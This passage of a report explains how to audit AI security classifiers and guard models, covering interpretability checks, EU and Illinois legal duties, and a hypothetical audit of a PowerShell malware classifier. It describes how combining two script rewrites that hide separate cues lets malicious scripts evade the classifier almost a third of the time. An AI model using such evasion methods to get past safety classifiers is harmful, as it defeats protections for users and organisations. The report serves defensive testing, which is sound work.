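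An auditor would also need a measure of whether an explanation helps experts judge the classifier's decisions. Experts review a mix of right and wrong decisions, with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly reject. An explanation that leads an analyst to accept a false negative is harmful, even if it describes the circuit accurately.

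Barez's standard for the circuit itself is less convincing. He proposes that a localisation is correct if an intervention based on it fixes the problem. But switching off any one of several heads in Llama Guard 2 improved its accuracy on perturbed text, so a successful repair doesn't identify the component that caused the fault.

Lan and colleagues are concerned with the quality of the interpretability study rather than the model. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, until a third found that both were partly right and that their methods made them impossible to compare. Their proposed guidelines match each common mistake with a check:

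| Mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| Showing only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples and report failures |
| Finding structure that isn't there | Run the same method on a random model or scrambled labels |
| Treating correlation as cause | Intervene on the component |
| Trusting one sparse autoencoder | Train several and see which features recur |
| Ignoring backup routes | Ablate components in several combinations |

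They also list ten steps for auditing a patching study. The auditor defines the behaviour, collects the model, code and data, and checks the original inputs, the altered inputs and the metric. The auditor then checks that the patched components match the claim and that the unpatched runs give sensible baselines. Finally, the auditor reproduces some of the results, repeats them with different settings and writes down the limitations.

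Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model flags urgent patients from short descriptions of their symptoms. The auditors reproduce the study's main results with new random seeds and find similar effect sizes. But the study had measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors recalculate using the difference between the "urgent" and "non-urgent" logits, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, and the auditors reject the study's conclusion.

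A patch can raise the probability of "malicious" without changing its margin over "benign", because a language model divides its probability among many possible words. For example, if the logits for "malicious" and "benign" are 2 and 1, and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 10, the probability of "malicious" is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+10)$, or 37%. If a patch only reduces that 10 to 2, the probability rises to 61% while the margin stays at 1. This can happen in a guard built by prompting a chat model, but not on a single input to a classifier with just two outputs, where the probability rises only when the margin does.

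Lan and colleagues don't want their checks to become a definitive test of a study's quality, and they stress that a study can pass a check and still be wrong. They also say the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced standard. An auditor using their guidelines today would have to decide how many alternative settings to try and how much disagreement to accept.

### What the law requires

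In the European Union, the main duty to document AI systems applies to those the AI Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps the rule that the documentation must contain at least the elements in Annex IV, and lets smaller companies provide them in a simplified form. Mahale quotes the two elements closest to interpretability, which are "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Neither mentions circuits or activations, and a provider could plausibly satisfy both with design documents and a guide to the classifier's scores.

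Many security classifiers will be exempt from this duty. Under Recital 55 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission takes the same approach in its draft guidelines of May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft excludes cybersecurity monitoring of an energy grid's networks from the high-risk class, but includes a system that monitors the grid's stability by looking for anomalies in operating data. A malware classifier in a power company's email gateway would probably be exempt. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't binding. It gives December 2027 as the expected start of the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, and August 2028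 for systems in regulated products.

The recital concerns only critical infrastructure, so it doesn't exempt cybersecurity as a whole. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk under the separate rules for regulated products. The 2026 amendments may have changed that. They exclude products that need a third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. But they also count a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A classifier that could shut down hospital equipment after a false alarm might fall under that rule. Law enforcement is another high-risk area, so a developer who sells a fake-speech detector to the police would need separate legal advice.

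A guard can also matter legally without being high-risk itself. The amended Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals list prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards should demonstrably prevent such output, or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A provider that relies on a guard for this purpose would need behavioural evidence, in the form of the guard's miss rate on rewritten prompts.

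Illinois has gone further on audits by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on auditors' access, reporting and record-keeping, but no particular kind of technical evidence. The law covers developers of the most capable general models, so it wouldn't apply to a company that sells only a script classifier. It could cover a frontier developer's guards if the developer's safety framework relies on them.

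None of these rules specifically requires mechanistic evidence, but contracts may do more to make it available. Under the amended EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers that covers the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A manufacturer that builds a classifier into a high-risk product could use that agreement to request the audit file and permission to run its own tests on the classifier's internals. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

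### A hypothetical audit

In an invented example, a company wants to run a PowerShell classifier on its employees' laptops. The laptops run 100,000 scripts a day, about 50 of them malicious. The classifier will block every script it labels malicious and let the rest run without further checks. The auditor has the full weights.

Before testing, the auditor and the company agree on limits of 3% for misses and 0.5% for false alarms on ordinary scripts. For each of twelve classes of rewrite, they also want 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With 200 independent scripts per class, this allows at most 4 misses, because a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would do that well only about 2.6% of the time. The audit then goes as follows:

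| Evidence | Result | Verdict at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scripts, all new to the developer | 42 of 2,000 attacks missed, 30 of 10,000 benign scripts flagged | Release |
| Twelve classes of rewrite, tested separately | No more than 3 misses in 200 for any class | Release |
| Patching two attention heads together | Average margin falls from 5.0 to −0.6 | Release, but run another test |
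| Two of the rewrites combined | 62 of 200 missed | Hold |
| The same combination, with a sandbox rule added | 2 of 200 get through | Release with limits |

The patching experiment used malicious scripts that download files. Patching one head alone left the margin at 4.6 and patching the other left it at 4.5, while patching random pairs of heads from the same layers left it at about 4.8. Further tests showed that one head responds to the name of the download command and the other to a web address written out in full. Either cue seemed to be enough for the classifier to flag a script, as in the OR gate example. The auditor therefore predicted that the classifier would miss more than 20 of 200 scripts if both cues were hidden at once, although hiding either one alone had caused almost no misses.

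The 62 misses in the combined test changed the verdict. An attacker who combines the two rewrites gets through almost a third of the time, and the company had planned to let those scripts run unchecked. The circuit finding alone didn't change the verdict, because there might have been no working script that hid both cues. If the combined test had produced 4 misses or fewer, the release would have gone ahead and the file would have recorded the circuit finding as a false lead.

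Queries alone could have found this fault, but the internal evidence saved the auditor time. Testing all 66 pairs of rewrites on 200 scripts each means 13,200 tests, which would take 1,100 hours if a person needs five minutes to check each rewritten script. A first pass with 20 scripts per pair would take 110 hours and would almost certainly have exposed this pair.

The company then offers to add a rule that sends every script containing both an alias and an address assembled from parts to a sandbox, whatever its score. About 400 scripts a day match the rule, and the sandbox can handle 1,000. On 200 new attacks, the classifier and the rule together let only 2 through. This result assumes that the sandbox recognises the attacks it runs, which needs a separate test. The auditor approves the release on condition that the company uses the rule. If the company had no sandbox, the auditor would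 still hold the release.

The developer also retrains the classifier on scripts that combine the two rewrites. The new version misses only 2 of 200 such scripts, but it misses 17 of 200 lower-case rewrites, compared with 1 for the old version. The auditor therefore holds back the new version, and the company releases the old one with the sandbox rule.

### When to audit again

The company will want to change the classifier after release, and a full audit after every change would be too expensive. The file can specify in advance how much of the audit each change requires:

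| Change | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including compressed ones | Everything |
| New prompt | All behavioural tests, and any circuit experiment that the verdict relies on |
| New threshold | The counts of misses and false alarms, which the auditor can recalculate from the saved margins |
| New preprocessing | All behavioural tests, including some very long scripts |
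| New version of PowerShell | The alias table, the checks on rewrites and any rule based on them |
| New kind of attack, or a confirmed miss outside the listed classes | Tests of that class, alone and combined with others |
| New use, such as removing a human reviewer | The limits and the verdict, even if the classifier is the same |

Laws tend to use a coarser trigger. The Illinois act requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to McCann FitzGerald, the EU's AI Act will cover a high-risk critical infrastructure system that was in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Adding a sentence to a prompt would hardly count as a significant design change, yet Fetterman's added instruction more than doubled the misses on case rewrites.

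Some triggers depend on noticing that the traffic or the attacks have changed. A rise in false alarms is easy to see because users complain, but misses are much harder to notice. In the hypothetical company, the classifier misses about one ordinary attack a day among nearly 100,000 scripts labelled benign. An analyst who reviewed 300 of those scripts at random each day would have about a 0.3% chance of finding that day's attack.

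A better check is to run a secret set of known attacks through an isolated copy of the live system every week, adding new attacks as they are discovered. The auditor should decide before release how many misses will trigger a new audit, because at that point nobody has a released product to defend.
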